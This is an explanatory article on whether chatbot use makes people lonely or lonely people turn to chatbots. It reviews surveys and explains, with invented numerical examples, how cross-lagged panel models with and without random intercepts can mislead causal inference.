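# Does chatbot use make people lonely, or do lonely people use chatbots? What within-person studies can and cannot show

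## Why loneliness and chatbot use go together: the possible explanations

People use chatbots mostly for practical things such as looking up facts, writing and homework. Some also turn to them for company, help with their feelings or advice about friends and family. They may use general assistants such as ChatGPT, or companion services such as Replika and Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) estimates from a May 2026 poll that 27% of US adults use AI for social, emotional and personal purposes.

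People who use chatbots for company are often lonelier than people who do not. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a survey by the polling company Gallup of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of the respondents had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers said they could not tell why. Young people might turn to AI because they are lonely, using AI might change their social lives, or other circumstances might explain the link.

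Parents, regulators and chatbot companies have a reason to limit or redesign chatbots if chatbots make people lonely. But if lonely people simply turn to chatbots, taking the chatbots away would leave them as lonely as before, or lonelier.

### Loneliness, isolation and kinds of use

Loneliness is the gap a person feels between the social contact they have and the contact they want, so a student in a crowded dormitory can be lonely. Social isolation is having little actual contact, whether or not the person minds. A widower who sees only his daughter, once a week, is isolated but may be content.

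Researchers therefore measure loneliness and social contact separately. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) used a common pair of questionnaires in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*. The three-item UCLA loneliness scale, scored from 3 to 9, asks how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. The six-item Lubben scale, scored from 0 to 30, measures contact by asking how many relatives and friends a person hears from, can confide in and can call on for help. A chatbot could easily reduce both loneliness and contact, by making people feel less lonely while taking up evenings they would otherwise have spent with friends.

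Social chatbot use means using a chatbot for company, conversation or personal advice rather than for practical tasks. It is a small part of how people use general assistants. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages dealt with relationships or personal reflection. Practical use may still affect loneliness, since the same paper found that people who paused their mostly practical chatbot use became less lonely.

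The two are also hard to separate. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, asked users of Character.AI to pick their main reason for using it, and 11.8% picked companionship. When the same people described their favourite chatbot in their own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Researchers would therefore be studying quite different groups of "social users" depending on whether they relied on the multiple-choice question or the free description.

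### What counts as an effect

The effect of chatbot use on a person's loneliness is the difference between how lonely they are and how lonely they would have been without the chatbot. Suppose a man scores 6 on a loneliness scale in January, starts talking to a chatbot every night, and scores 7 in March. Suppose also that his closest friend moved abroad in February, and that without the chatbot he would have scored 8. Then the chatbot lowered his loneliness by one point, even though he is lonelier than he was in January.

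Nobody can observe how lonely chatbot users would have been if they had never used a chatbot. Statisticians call this a counterfactual, and every study of effects has to estimate it from something else. A survey that compares users with non-users takes the non-users' loneliness as the estimate. The comparison is fair only if the users would have been about as lonely as the non-users without chatbots.

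### Four explanations for the same numbers

Selection means that people who are already lonely, or becoming so, take up chatbots or use them more. An effect means that use itself raises or lowers loneliness. Both can happen at once. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* raises the worrying possibility that lonely and socially anxious people are the most likely to seek out companion chatbots and also have the most to lose, because time with a chatbot cuts into the little practice they get with other people. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a twelve-month study whose results suggest both selection and an effect. Finally, a common cause, or confounder, may raise both chatbot use and loneliness without either influencing the other. Moving to a new city could do this, as could a lasting tendency to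 anxiety and low mood.

An invented survey of 1,000 people shows how hard these are to tell apart.

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a chatbot | 120 | 105 | 225 |
| Does not | 180 | 595 | 775 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Of the 225 users, 53% are lonely. Of the 775 non-users, 23% are.

Selection alone can produce these figures. Suppose 300 people were lonely before they had heard of chatbots. Later, 40% of them (120 people) and 15% of the other 700 (105 people) start using one. If nobody's loneliness changes afterwards, the result is the table above.

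An effect of chatbot use on loneliness can also produce the same table by itself. Suppose a phone company gives chatbots to 225 of the 1,000 people by lottery, so loneliness doesn't affect who gets one. At the start, 52 of the 225 winners and 180 of the 775 losers are lonely, about 23% of each group. Chatbot use then makes another 68 winners lonely, which brings their total to 120 and makes every cell of the table match again.

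A common cause can also produce this gap. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 people have recently moved to a new town, and 195 of them use a chatbot. Of the 600 who stayed put, 30 use one. Within each group, users and non-users are equally lonely. Among movers, 60% of both are lonely (117 of 195 users and 123 of 205 non-users), and among stayers, 10% of both are (3 of 30 and 57 of 570). In the two groups combined, though, 120 of 225 users are lonely, compared with 180 of 775 non-users. The whole gap arises because movers make up most of the users but only about a quarter of the non-users.

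The problem fits on one line. Write X for the share of users who would have been lonely without a chatbot. Then

53% − 23% = (53% − X) + (X − 23%).

The first bracket on the right is the effect of use on the users, and the second is the gap that would have existed anyway. The survey gives the 53 and the 23 but no information about X, so every row below fits the survey perfectly.

| What happened | Users who would have been lonely anyway | Users who are lonely | Effect of use |
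|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 120 (X = 53%) | 120 | none |
| Common cause alone | 120 (X = 53%) | 120 | none |
| Effect alone | 52 (X = 23%) | 120 | 68 more lonely people |
| Selection, and use does harm | 90 (X = 40%) | 120 | 30 more lonely people |
| Selection, and use helps | 150 (X = 67%) | 120 | 30 fewer lonely people |

People most often overlook the bottom row. If chatbots attract enough lonely people, users can be more than twice as likely as non-users to be lonely even while the chatbots are helping them. A larger sample would not help here, because it would only make the estimates of 53 and 23 more precise.

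### What one-time surveys have found

Real surveys produce tables much like the invented one. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* describes a survey of 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4 to 12, who answered between May 2025 and March 2026. About 21% had asked a chatbot for help with feelings or relationships. These students reported more loneliness than the others, and 57.7% of them met the researchers' criteria for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the others.

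That makes serious problems nearly twice as common among the users. After the researchers adjusted for demographics, loneliness, a sense of mattering to others and use of AI for schoolwork, the excess fell to 26%. Much of the raw gap therefore overlaps with other differences between the two groups. Even the 26% is hard to interpret, because the researchers adjusted for loneliness. If chatbot use had harmed some students by making them lonelier, the adjustment would have removed that harm along with the confounding.

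Zhang and colleagues studied only people who already used a chatbot. They recruited 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked with at least three of its characters. They measured well-being as the average of six questions, only one of which was about loneliness, so their results are only partly about loneliness. People who named companionship as their main purpose had lower well-being than people with other purposes, by 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70), with overall intensity of use held constant. The gap was wider among heavier users. More intense use was itself associated with higher well-being, at least when the researchers measured purpose by questionnaire. In the models that used chat transcripts donated by 237 people, that association disappeared, but companionship use was still associated with lower well-being.

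People with few close friends and relatives were somewhat more likely to say they used chatbots for companionship. This looks like selection, but time with chatbots may also have left them with fewer friends. In *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of regular users of companion chatbots, heavier users also had smaller social networks, and either could have come first. Zhang and colleagues interpret their main result both ways and state that data from a single point in time cannot establish causality.

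Public accounts of the study dropped some of that caution. The university's own news item, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), has a causal headline, though "may" qualifies it. An entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, OECD's *AI Companions Linked to Increased Loneliness and Poorer Well-Being* (2026), leaves out the "may" and classes the finding as a case in which use "directly led to" psychological harm, which nothing in the survey supports.

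The largest survey of adults measured depression, which often accompanies loneliness but is distinct from it. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 20,847 people surveyed in April and May 2025. It measured symptoms with the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. After adjustment for age, income, education and other demographics, people who used AI daily scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.62). People who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than people who never used it, so the heaviest users did not score higher than daily users. These differences are small on a 27-point scale, but daily users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression.

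Perlis and colleagues found that personal use of AI was associated with more depressive symptoms, but use for work or school was not. This difference may not reflect companionship, because "personal" use in this survey includes asking for a recipe or planning a holiday as well as confiding in a chatbot, and depressed people may have more personal matters to ask about. They write that their results are consistent with AI use causing symptoms, symptoms causing AI use, or neither.

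In Guangzhou the association was reversed, with chatbot users less lonely than non-users. Between March and May 2026, Chen and colleagues questioned 427 people aged 60 or over, recruited through six community health centres. They counted as users the 168 who had talked to an AI system in the past three months for company, to share experiences or feelings, or for reassurance. People who used AI only for practical purposes counted as non-users. Users averaged 5.01 on the 3-to-9 loneliness scale, against 5.87 for non-users, even though they were more isolated from other people (14.36 against 16.57 on the contact scale).

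The gap widened to about 1.2 points when the researchers compared people with equal amounts of human contact. It was 1.6 points among respondents with few contacts and 0.7 among the well connected. One natural reading is that talking with AI comforts people who have few others to talk to.

But selection could produce the same pattern. The users were better educated and more at ease with smartphones, and although the analysis adjusts for both, it has no measure of how lonely people were before they started using AI. Older people with long-standing loneliness may be less inclined to try something new. People who tried AI, felt no better and gave up more than three months earlier would now be counted as non-users, which makes the remaining users look less lonely. Bereavement, an obvious candidate for a common cause, does not explain the result. Recently bereaved people were lonelier by almost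 a point, but they made up 19% of users and 17% of non-users, so bereavement would, if anything, make users lonelier as a group.

Among the Guangzhou users, each additional point on a five-point measure of emotional dependence on AI went with 0.75 more points of loneliness. So although users in this sample were less lonely than non-users on average, the more dependent users were lonelier than the casual ones. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Their statistical model, which accounts for about half the variation in loneliness, found that neuroticism (a lasting proneness to worry and low mood), the size of a person's social network and problematic use did predict it.

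These surveys differ in age group, country, outcome and, above all, which groups they compare, so their results can differ in sign without any of them being wrong. They do show that chatbot users are not always lonelier. None of them supplies X.

### Differences between people and changes within one person

All of these surveys compare one person with another. A between-person difference is a difference in people's usual levels, as when one woman generally talks to chatbots more than her neighbour does and is generally lonelier. A within-person change is a person's departure from their own usual level, as when she talks to the chatbot more than she normally would this week. The link between chatbot use and loneliness can be positive between people and negative within each person, or the reverse. Here are three invented people, each observed in a light week and a heavy week of chatbot use,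 with loneliness on the 3-to-9 scale.

| | Light week | Heavy week | Usual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 hours, loneliness 4 | 2 hours, loneliness 3 | 1 hour, loneliness 3.5 |
| Ben | 4 hours, loneliness 6 | 6 hours, loneliness 5 | 5 hours, loneliness 5.5 |
| Carla | 8 hours, loneliness 8 | 10 hours, loneliness 7 | 9 hours, loneliness 7.5 |

In the last column, a person who uses chatbots four hours more than another scores two points higher on loneliness. Within each row, the same person scores one point lower in a week with two more hours of use. A one-time survey covers only one week for each person. Whichever week that is, Carla is both the heaviest user and the loneliest, and the survey can't show that she is less lonely in the weeks when she uses chatbots more.

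For the question of effects, the rows are closer to what matters. Asking what chatbot use does to Carla means asking how Carla would feel with less of it, and Carla in a light week is a better guide to that than Ana is. Ana may differ from her in temperament, health, marriage and a dozen other ways. Carla in a light week has the same temperament and the same childhood as Carla in a heavy one. (Her circumstances may still have changed between the two weeks, and that problem does not go away so easily.)

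In a panel study, researchers question the same people repeatedly, so they have a record of how lonely people were before they took up a chatbot. Assuming nothing else changed in the meantime, an earlier round of questions in the example of the 1,000 people would have found 120 lonely people among the future users if selection were the only explanation, and 52 if an effect of chatbot use were the only one. Researchers can also compare each person with their own usual level, so that they don't mistake stable differences between people for consequences of use. Zhang and colleagues propose a study of this kind as the next step for their own question. It would measure chatbot use and well-being at two times and test whether earlier use predicts later well-being or earlier well-being predicts later use.

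## Cross-lagged panel models, with and without random intercepts

The two-wave study that Zhang and colleagues propose would rely on a cross-lagged panel model (CLPM). *Testing Prospective Effects in Longitudinal Research* (Orth, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes cross-lagged regression as by far the most common way to test whether one psychological variable leads to later changes in another. The model estimates both the effect of chatbot use on later loneliness and the effect of loneliness on later use, but both estimates can be badly wrong. Methodologists have argued for the past decade about how to fix the model and whether the fix creates new problems.

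### The basic model

The CLPM consists of two regressions. Write L for loneliness, U for social chatbot use and t for the wave:

L(t) = a + b·L(t−1) + c·U(t−1) + e(t)

U(t) = a′ + b′·U(t−1) + c′·L(t−1) + e′(t)

The constants a and a′ set the average level at each wave. The autoregressive coefficients b and b′ measure how well people keep their place relative to others. If b is close to 1, the loneliest people in January are still the loneliest in March. If it is close to 0, January's scores barely predict March's.

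Researchers are usually most interested in the cross-lagged coefficients, c and c′. The coefficient c compares people who were equally lonely in January but differed in how much they used chatbots. If c is positive, the heavier users tend to be lonelier in March, which is consistent with chatbots making people lonely. The coefficient c′ compares people who used chatbots equally in January but differed in how lonely they were. If c′ is positive, the lonelier people tend to use chatbots more in March, which is consistent with selection, where lonely people turn to chatbots.

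The error terms e and e′ stand for everything else that affected a person's loneliness or use between the waves. They can correlate, so the model allows for events such as a breakup in February that raises both loneliness and chatbot use in March.

Researchers mostly report these coefficients in standard deviations. A c of 0.10 means that someone whose use in January is one standard deviation above average will, on average, be 0.1 standard deviations lonelier in March than an average user who started out equally lonely. With only two waves, the model is an ordinary multiple regression that controls for the earlier outcome. Orth and colleagues point out that any criticism of the CLPM therefore also applies to a great many studies that don't use the term.

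Psychologists call c and c′ "cross-lagged effects", but they are estimated links that may not reflect real effects. Controlling for January's loneliness doesn't settle whether they do, because it compares people with equal scores in January, who may not be equally lonely in general.

### How stable differences turn into apparent effects

Suppose loneliness and chatbot use each have a variance of 1. Half of each variance comes from a stable trait, which is a person's usual level, and half comes from noise that is independent from wave to wave, such as the effect of a bad or busy week. The two traits have a covariance of 0.3, perhaps because an anxious temperament raises both. Neither loneliness nor chatbot use affects the other.

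Since only the traits persist, loneliness at wave 1 correlates 0.5 with loneliness at wave 2. Use at wave 1 correlates 0.3 with loneliness at either wave. The standard formula for a regression with two predictors then gives

c = (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²) = 0.15 / 0.91 ≈ 0.16.

The example is symmetrical, so c′ is also 0.16. A researcher who found these numbers might well report a vicious circle in which chatbot use makes people lonelier and loneliness makes them use chatbots more. With 500 participants the standard error would be about 0.04, so both estimates would be highly significant, and a larger sample would only make the researcher more confident.

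The false result comes from people returning to their usual level of loneliness. Suppose two people both report average loneliness in January, but one is an average chatbot user and the other is a heavy user. Heavy users in this example are usually lonelier than average, so the heavy user was probably less lonely than usual that week. By March, the heavy user's loneliness has on average gone back up. This rise can look like an effect of chatbot use because controlling for one week's loneliness doesn't control for a person's usual level.

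*The Spurious Prospective Associations Model (SPAM)* presents a general version of this example, in which an overarching trait such as negativity shapes two narrower characteristics. The two characteristics don't influence each other, but the model still predicts cross-lagged effects in both directions. These false effects can be considerable. If earlier use, earlier loneliness and later loneliness all correlated with one another at 0.5 because of one common cause, the formula above would give 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33. An example in a commentary on *The longitudinal impact of emotional intelligence and psychological empowerment* has a false effect of the same size.

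The commentary includes a simple check that predicts the change in the outcome three times, holding constant its earlier level, then its later level, then neither. In the invented data, heavier use at wave 1 goes with a rise in loneliness of 0.16 in the first analysis, a fall of 0.16 in the second, and no change in the third. Such disagreement suggests that the estimated effect may be spurious but doesn't prove it, because a real effect can also produce this pattern when use and loneliness already correlate strongly at wave 1.

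Real data also give reason to distrust the cross-lagged panel model. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* reports significant cross-lagged effects in 98% of variable pairs picked at random from a large longitudinal study. The only requirement was that the two variables correlate between 0.20 and 0.70 at a single time. The median effect was larger than the median in published research. Some of the pairs may have involved real influence, but a test that comes out positive for nearly any two correlated variables gives little support to a particular theory about chatbot use and loneliness, which are correlated in many samples.

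### Separating the usual level from the departure

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that stable traits can mislead researchers using the cross-lagged panel model (CLPM) about whether one variable influences another, which of two influences is stronger, and whether an influence is positive or negative. They proposed the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model (RI-CLPM), which splits each score into three parts before estimating any paths.

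In her light week, Carla, the heaviest user in the earlier three-person example, used chatbots for 8 hours and scored 8 on loneliness. Suppose she belongs to a large panel whose members average 3 hours and a loneliness score of 5 at that wave.

| | Loneliness | Hours of use |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the whole panel at this wave (grand mean) | 5 | 3 |
| Carla's usual distance from the average (random intercept) | +2.5 | +6 |
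| Carla's departure from her own usual level (within-person deviation) | +0.5 | −1 |
| Carla's score | 8 | 8 |

The grand mean can differ from wave to wave, which accounts for anything that shifts everybody equally, such as the arrival of winter. Each person's random intercepts stay the same at all waves. The random intercepts for loneliness and use can correlate, and this correlation captures the fact that people who generally use chatbots more are also generally lonelier.

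What remains is the within-person deviation, written here in small letters, and the model's paths connect only these deviations:

l(t) = p·l(t−1) + q·u(t−1) + e(t)

u(t) = p′·u(t−1) + q′·l(t−1) + e′(t)

These equations have the same form as the CLPM's, but the coefficients have different meanings. If Carla was lonelier than usual in January, the autoregressive coefficient p measures how much of that excess is left in March. It no longer measures whether lonely people stay lonelier than others. The cross-lagged coefficient q measures whether people who used chatbots more than usual are later lonelier than usual, beyond what carried over from their earlier loneliness.

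The reverse path, q′, shows whether people use chatbots more than usual after a period when they were lonelier than usual. People may also take up chatbots because they have always been lonely. q′ doesn't capture this form of selection, which instead contributes to the correlation between the random intercepts, as do common causes and any long-standing effects of use. A q′ of zero is therefore not evidence that lonely people aren't drawn to chatbots.

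#### Why the model needs three waves

Two variables measured at two waves give four sets of scores, which have ten variances and covariances. The CLPM estimates ten parameters from these: three for the first wave, four for the paths, and three for the errors. The RI-CLPM adds three more, the variances of the two random intercepts and their covariance, so two waves don't provide enough information to estimate it. Three waves provide 21 variances and covariances, which is enough for the RI-CLPM's 20 parameters, even if every path may change from one lag to the next.

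The third wave helps distinguish a stable trait from a fading influence, because only the fading influence produces correlations that weaken as the waves get further apart. In the invented data, loneliness at wave 1 correlates 0.5 with loneliness at both wave 2 and wave 3, since the trait never fades. A CLPM that fits the first two waves perfectly would predict a correlation of only 0.27 between waves 1 and 3.

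Three waves may still not be enough. Cao (2026), in *The Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model as a Statistical Model*, derived the exact condition under which the data determine a single set of coefficients. If the paths stay the same from lag to lag, the condition fails when some combination of the deviations carries over in full from each wave to the next. A deviation that never fades is indistinguishable from a trait, even with more waves. A person who loses a spouse and stays lonelier for the whole study comes close to this case.

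#### What the CLPM reports when the RI-CLPM is true

Cao also worked out which coefficients the CLPM gives, in an unlimited sample, if people really behave as the RI-CLPM describes. The formulas can be applied to the invented example by adding a real within-person effect of use on later loneliness, q, and leaving everything else unchanged. The CLPM's coefficient then becomes

c = (0.15 + 0.5q) / 0.91.

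| Real within-person effect of use (q) | What the CLPM reports (c) |
|---|---|
| +0.2 | +0.27 |
| 0 | +0.16 |
| −0.1 | +0.11 |
| −0.3 | 0 |
| −0.4 | −0.05 |

In the third row, chatbots make people less lonely, but the CLPM estimate implies that they make people lonelier. In the fourth, chatbots substantially reduce loneliness, but the estimate shows no benefit. The bias can also understate harm. If the two traits were uncorrelated, a real effect of +0.2 would be estimated as only +0.1, because half of the variation in use would be stable and unrelated to loneliness. In simulations under realistic conditions, Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, also found that the CLPM is very likely to produce spurious effects and sometimes underestimates real ones.

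#### The cost in precision

Adding random intercepts makes the estimates less certain. *A better cross-lagged panel model, from Hamaker et al. (2015)* (2017), a tutorial with open data and code, applies both models to three waves of data on 405 children's antisocial behaviour and reading skills. From the first wave to the second, the estimated path from reading to later antisocial behaviour was −0.09 in both models. Its standard error was 0.10 in the CLPM and 0.46 in the RI-CLPM, so the RI-CLPM estimate is compatible with a wide range of positive and negative effects.

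The autoregressive path for antisocial behaviour over the same interval fell from 0.54 in the CLPM to 0.16 in the RI-CLPM. Much of what looked like carry-over in the CLPM was stable differences between children. The RI-CLPM also fitted the data clearly better. A panel study of chatbot users can easily end up the same way, with a better-fitting model but a cross-lagged estimate too imprecise to use. A finding of "no significant within-person effect" means very little unless the confidence interval is narrow.

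### The dispute over random intercepts

Orth and colleagues accept that the RI-CLPM is the right choice for questions about within-person change, but argue that many theories are not about such change. In their example, psychologists expect children of warm parents to develop higher self-esteem than children of cold parents. If parents' warmth hardly varies over the years, the RI-CLPM assigns nearly all the differences in warmth between them to the random intercept, and the cross-lagged path cannot show any influence of those differences on self-esteem. The path only shows what happens after a child has received more warmth than usual.

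This objection is a serious one for chatbots. Someone who has talked to a companion for two hours every night since before the study began contributes almost nothing to q, yet many parents and regulators worry about this kind of user. The RI-CLPM can show what follows when people use chatbots more than they normally do, which may differ from what follows years of steady use.

Orth and colleagues add that deviations in the RI-CLPM must keep returning to a fixed usual level, so the model captures temporary effects and misses lasting ones. They also doubt that usual levels stay fixed over many years. For chatbot use, this is doubtful even over much shorter periods, because many people have only just started. Suppose a woman starts using a companion chatbot every day halfway through a four-wave study and continues to the end. The model estimates her usual level as somewhere between no use and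 daily use, though she never used it that much at any wave. It then treats her lasting change as two low deviations followed by two high ones.

Their empirical case is weaker. They applied seven models to self-esteem and depression data from ten samples of 326 to 8,259 people. Only the CLPM and the RI-CLPM produced usable estimates every time. The estimated effects of self-esteem on later depression spanned a range of 0.09 with the CLPM and 0.19 with the RI-CLPM. Most or all of the extra spread seems to be noise, since the RI-CLPM's confidence intervals within single samples were also about twice as wide. But the consistency of the CLPM estimates doesn't show that they are correct. In the invented example, every large sample would give an incorrect CLPM coefficient near 0.16.

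The CLPM's more serious problem is confounding. It is reasonable to ask whether habitual users are lonelier than they would have been as light users, but answering this question about differences between people still requires an unconfounded comparison. The CLPM compares habitual users with light users who had the same loneliness score at one earlier wave, which leaves temperament, health and much of their social life uncontrolled. Lucas argues that defenders of the CLPM overlook such limitations, which methodologists have long known about.

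Researchers can instead try to measure the missing factors. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model*, a reply to Lucas, distinguishes two ways to deal with confounding, which are adjusting for characteristics that researchers have observed and using random intercepts to account for stable characteristics they have not observed. The reply argues that adjustment is reasonable in many settings and that a blanket rule in favour of random intercepts is premature. For chatbots, researchers could adjust for neuroticism and the size of people's social networks, both of which predicted loneliness in the survey by Liu and colleagues. If the measured factors captured everything that links the traits in the invented example, the false effect of 0.16 would disappear. If they captured only part of it, some of the false effect would remain, and researchers could not tell from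 the data how much.

#### When the usual level is an illusion

Random intercepts remove unmeasured confounding only if the confounder is constant over the study, affects the scores equally at every wave, and is unrelated to the within-person deviations. In *Spurious effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel models*, Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues (2026) simulated data in which a shared state that changed slowly from wave to wave affected both variables. The RI-CLPM produced spurious cross-lagged effects from these data.

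Both models can give nonzero cross-lagged coefficients when neither variable influences the other. Suppose half the variance in loneliness and half the variance in chatbot use come from one shared condition, such as current life stress, which correlates 0.8 from one wave to the next. The rest is noise, and there are no stable traits. The CLPM then gives cross-lagged coefficients of 0.27 in both directions. The RI-CLPM, fitted to three waves, gives coefficients of 0.11 and wrongly attributes about 30% of the variance to stable traits.

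So the RI-CLPM misestimates both the traits and the influence, but its estimate of the influence is less wrong than the CLPM's. Bailey, Hübner and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory traits*, found the same pattern in more elaborate simulations with many changing causes. The RI-CLPM sometimes detected traits that were not there, but its cross-lagged estimates were still less biased than the CLPM's. Confounders that change over time are a problem for every within-person method, so they are not a particular reason to go back to the CLPM.

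Sorjonen and colleagues also reanalysed data on self-esteem and problematic eating from 1,856 Dutch teenagers. Depending on the analysis, higher self-esteem seemed to be followed by more problematic eating, less of it, or no change. They concluded that the effects reported in an earlier paper may have been statistical artifacts, and advise researchers to check RI-CLPM results with other methods, such as subtracting each person's average from their scores.

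*Random Intercepts and Slopes in Longitudinal Models* uses derivations, simulations and real data to show that random intercepts may also lead researchers to underestimate slow effects, because the intercepts absorb the intermediate steps. If nightly conversations with a companion chatbot led people to see less of their friends, and the weakened friendships made them lonely a year later, the random intercept could absorb part of that harm. Adding random slopes, which let each person follow their own straight-line trend, can worsen the underestimate, because the trend may itself result from chatbot use.

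#### How much the choice matters in practice

In *Effect Size Guidelines for Cross-Lagged Effects*, Orth, Meier and colleagues (2022) collected 146 cross-lagged effects estimated with both models on the same data. The average difference between the models was almost exactly zero, but this doesn't show that they give similar estimates, because positive and negative differences can cancel out. If one study's effect shrank from +0.10 to +0.05 and another's from −0.10 to −0.05, the average difference would be zero although both effects had halved. The estimates from the two models correlated at only 0.37, so one model's estimate is a poor predictor of the other's.

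*Are Cross-Lagged Effect Estimates Larger in the Traditional Cross-Lagged Panel Model* has more direct evidence, from 5 studies of self-esteem and depression and 14 studies of school achievement and academic self-concept. In both sets, the RI-CLPM gave smaller effects with larger standard errors than the traditional model. According to the paper's derivations, this is expected mainly when the two variables are strongly related between people and the within-person effects are small, which could well be true of chatbot use and loneliness.

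Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, replied to defenders of the CLPM that the debate over models is too narrow. She argued that researchers should first decide how quickly the process they are studying unfolds and exactly what they want to know, and only then choose a design and a model. They should also consider designs other than correlational panels. For example, a chatbot might relieve loneliness within minutes but weaken friendships over a year. Waves three months apart would miss the relief, and a six-month study would end before the friendships had suffered.

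For panels of chatbot users, the RI-CLPM is still the better default. Temperament and social circumstances are fairly stable and closely tied to loneliness, so a CLPM without good measures of them deserves little trust. But the RI-CLPM's cross-lagged path describes only what follows departures from a person's usual level, so researchers who want to know about years of steady use need another design.

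### Influence within a single wave

In both models, cross-lagged paths run only from one wave to the next, often over months, but a conversation with a chatbot may change how lonely someone feels the same evening. Adding random intercepts doesn't fix this. In *Can Cross-Lagged Panel Modeling Be Relied on to Establish Cross-Lagged Effects?*, Muthén and Asparouhov (2024) examined what happens when variables influence each other within a wave, and concluded that the method can't be relied on for this purpose.

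Suppose chatbot use affects loneliness only within the same wave, with a strength of 0.3, and use at one wave carries over to the next with a strength of 0.6. January's use then predicts March's loneliness because it predicts March's use. A cross-lagged model with no path for same-wave influence gives a lagged effect of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, even though January's use has no direct effect on March's loneliness.

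In this example, the researcher would be right that chatbot use raises loneliness and wrong only about when. A worse error is possible if use reduces loneliness within the same wave, with a strength of −0.3, but increases it by the next wave, with a strength of 0.18. The lagged coefficient is then 0.18 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0, and the researcher would wrongly report that chatbot use has no effect on loneliness.

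If influence runs both ways within a wave, the distortion involves both paths. Write r for the same-wave influence of use on loneliness, r′ for that of loneliness on use, q for the true lagged influence of use on loneliness, and p′ for the carry-over of use. From Muthén and Asparouhov's equations, the lagged coefficient that researchers would estimate is

(q + r·p′) / (1 − r·r′).

It equals q only in special cases, for instance when r and r′ are both zero.

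Often the data cannot show which account is correct. Muthén and Asparouhov present six models for three waves, among them the ordinary CLPM, a model with only same-wave influences in both directions, and models that combine lagged paths with a same-wave path in one direction. All six have the same number of coefficients and fit any data set equally well. Adding random intercepts does not change this equivalence. A good fit for the cross-lagged version is therefore no evidence against the others.

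Researchers can sometimes estimate same-wave influences by assuming that these stay constant across waves while other features of the process, especially the carry-over, change. If nothing about the process changes over time, the model cannot be estimated. Muthén and Asparouhov tested such a model, with random intercepts and five waves, on simulated data that included a medium-sized same-wave effect. With 1,000 people, the model detected the effect in at least 84% of runs. With 500 people, it did so in between 56% and 79% of runs, depending on how they calculated the confidence interval. Detection rates were mostly lower with fewer waves.

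In another simulation, self-esteem influenced depression within the same wave, and depression had no influence on self-esteem. Muthén and Asparouhov then fitted a model that allowed same-wave influence only in the wrong direction. It fitted just as well as the correct model and gave large, statistically significant effects of depression on self-esteem. They recommend trying several models and conclude that panel data can often support a claim about which variable influences which, but much less often a claim about how long the influence takes. A report that "chatbot use in January increased loneliness in March" is therefore weak evidence that the effect took two months. Measuring people more often, for example by experience sampling, shortens the period in which same-wave influence can go undetected.

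### Reading the size of a coefficient

*Effect Size Guidelines for Cross-Lagged Effects* argues that cross-lagged effects shouldn't be judged by the standard psychologists often use for correlations, in which 0.10 is small, 0.30 medium and 0.50 large. Nearly all cross-lagged effects are small by that standard. One reason it doesn't apply is that the variables are measured months or years apart. Another is that the model has already removed what the outcome's earlier level and its initial correlation with the predictor can explain. If loneliness is highly stable, little change is left for chatbot use, or anything else, to predict.

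Orth and colleagues therefore based new benchmarks on published research. They gathered 1,028 effects from CLPMs and 302 from RI-CLPMs, drawn from 174 samples with a typical lag of one year. They propose calling 0.03 small, 0.07 medium and 0.12 large for both models. These values are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the CLPM effects.

By these benchmarks, the false effect of 0.16 in the invented example would count as large. The benchmarks compare an estimate with other published estimates, some unknown share of which also reflect stable differences between people, and don't measure whether an effect matters to anyone. If loneliness on the 3-to-9 scale has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a "medium" effect of 0.07 means one standard deviation more chatbot use goes with about a tenth of a point more loneliness at the next wave.

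Researchers also compare the two standardized cross-lagged paths, but the larger path is not necessarily the stronger effect, because standardizing multiplies each path by the standard deviation of its predictor and divides it by that of its outcome. A standardized path of 0.15 from loneliness to use and 0.07 from use to loneliness therefore doesn't establish that selection is the stronger force. Suppose that in two groups, each extra hour of weekly use adds 0.1 points to later loneliness, and each extra point of loneliness adds 0.1 hours to later weekly use. Loneliness has a standard deviation of 1.5 points in both groups, but chatbot use varies more in the first. The first group will then have a larger standardized path from use to loneliness and a smaller one from loneliness to use, even though the unstandardized effects are the same in both groups.

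| | Use varies widely (SD 3 hours) | Use varies little (SD 1 hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Standardized path from use to loneliness | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Standardized path from loneliness to use | 0.05 | 0.15 |

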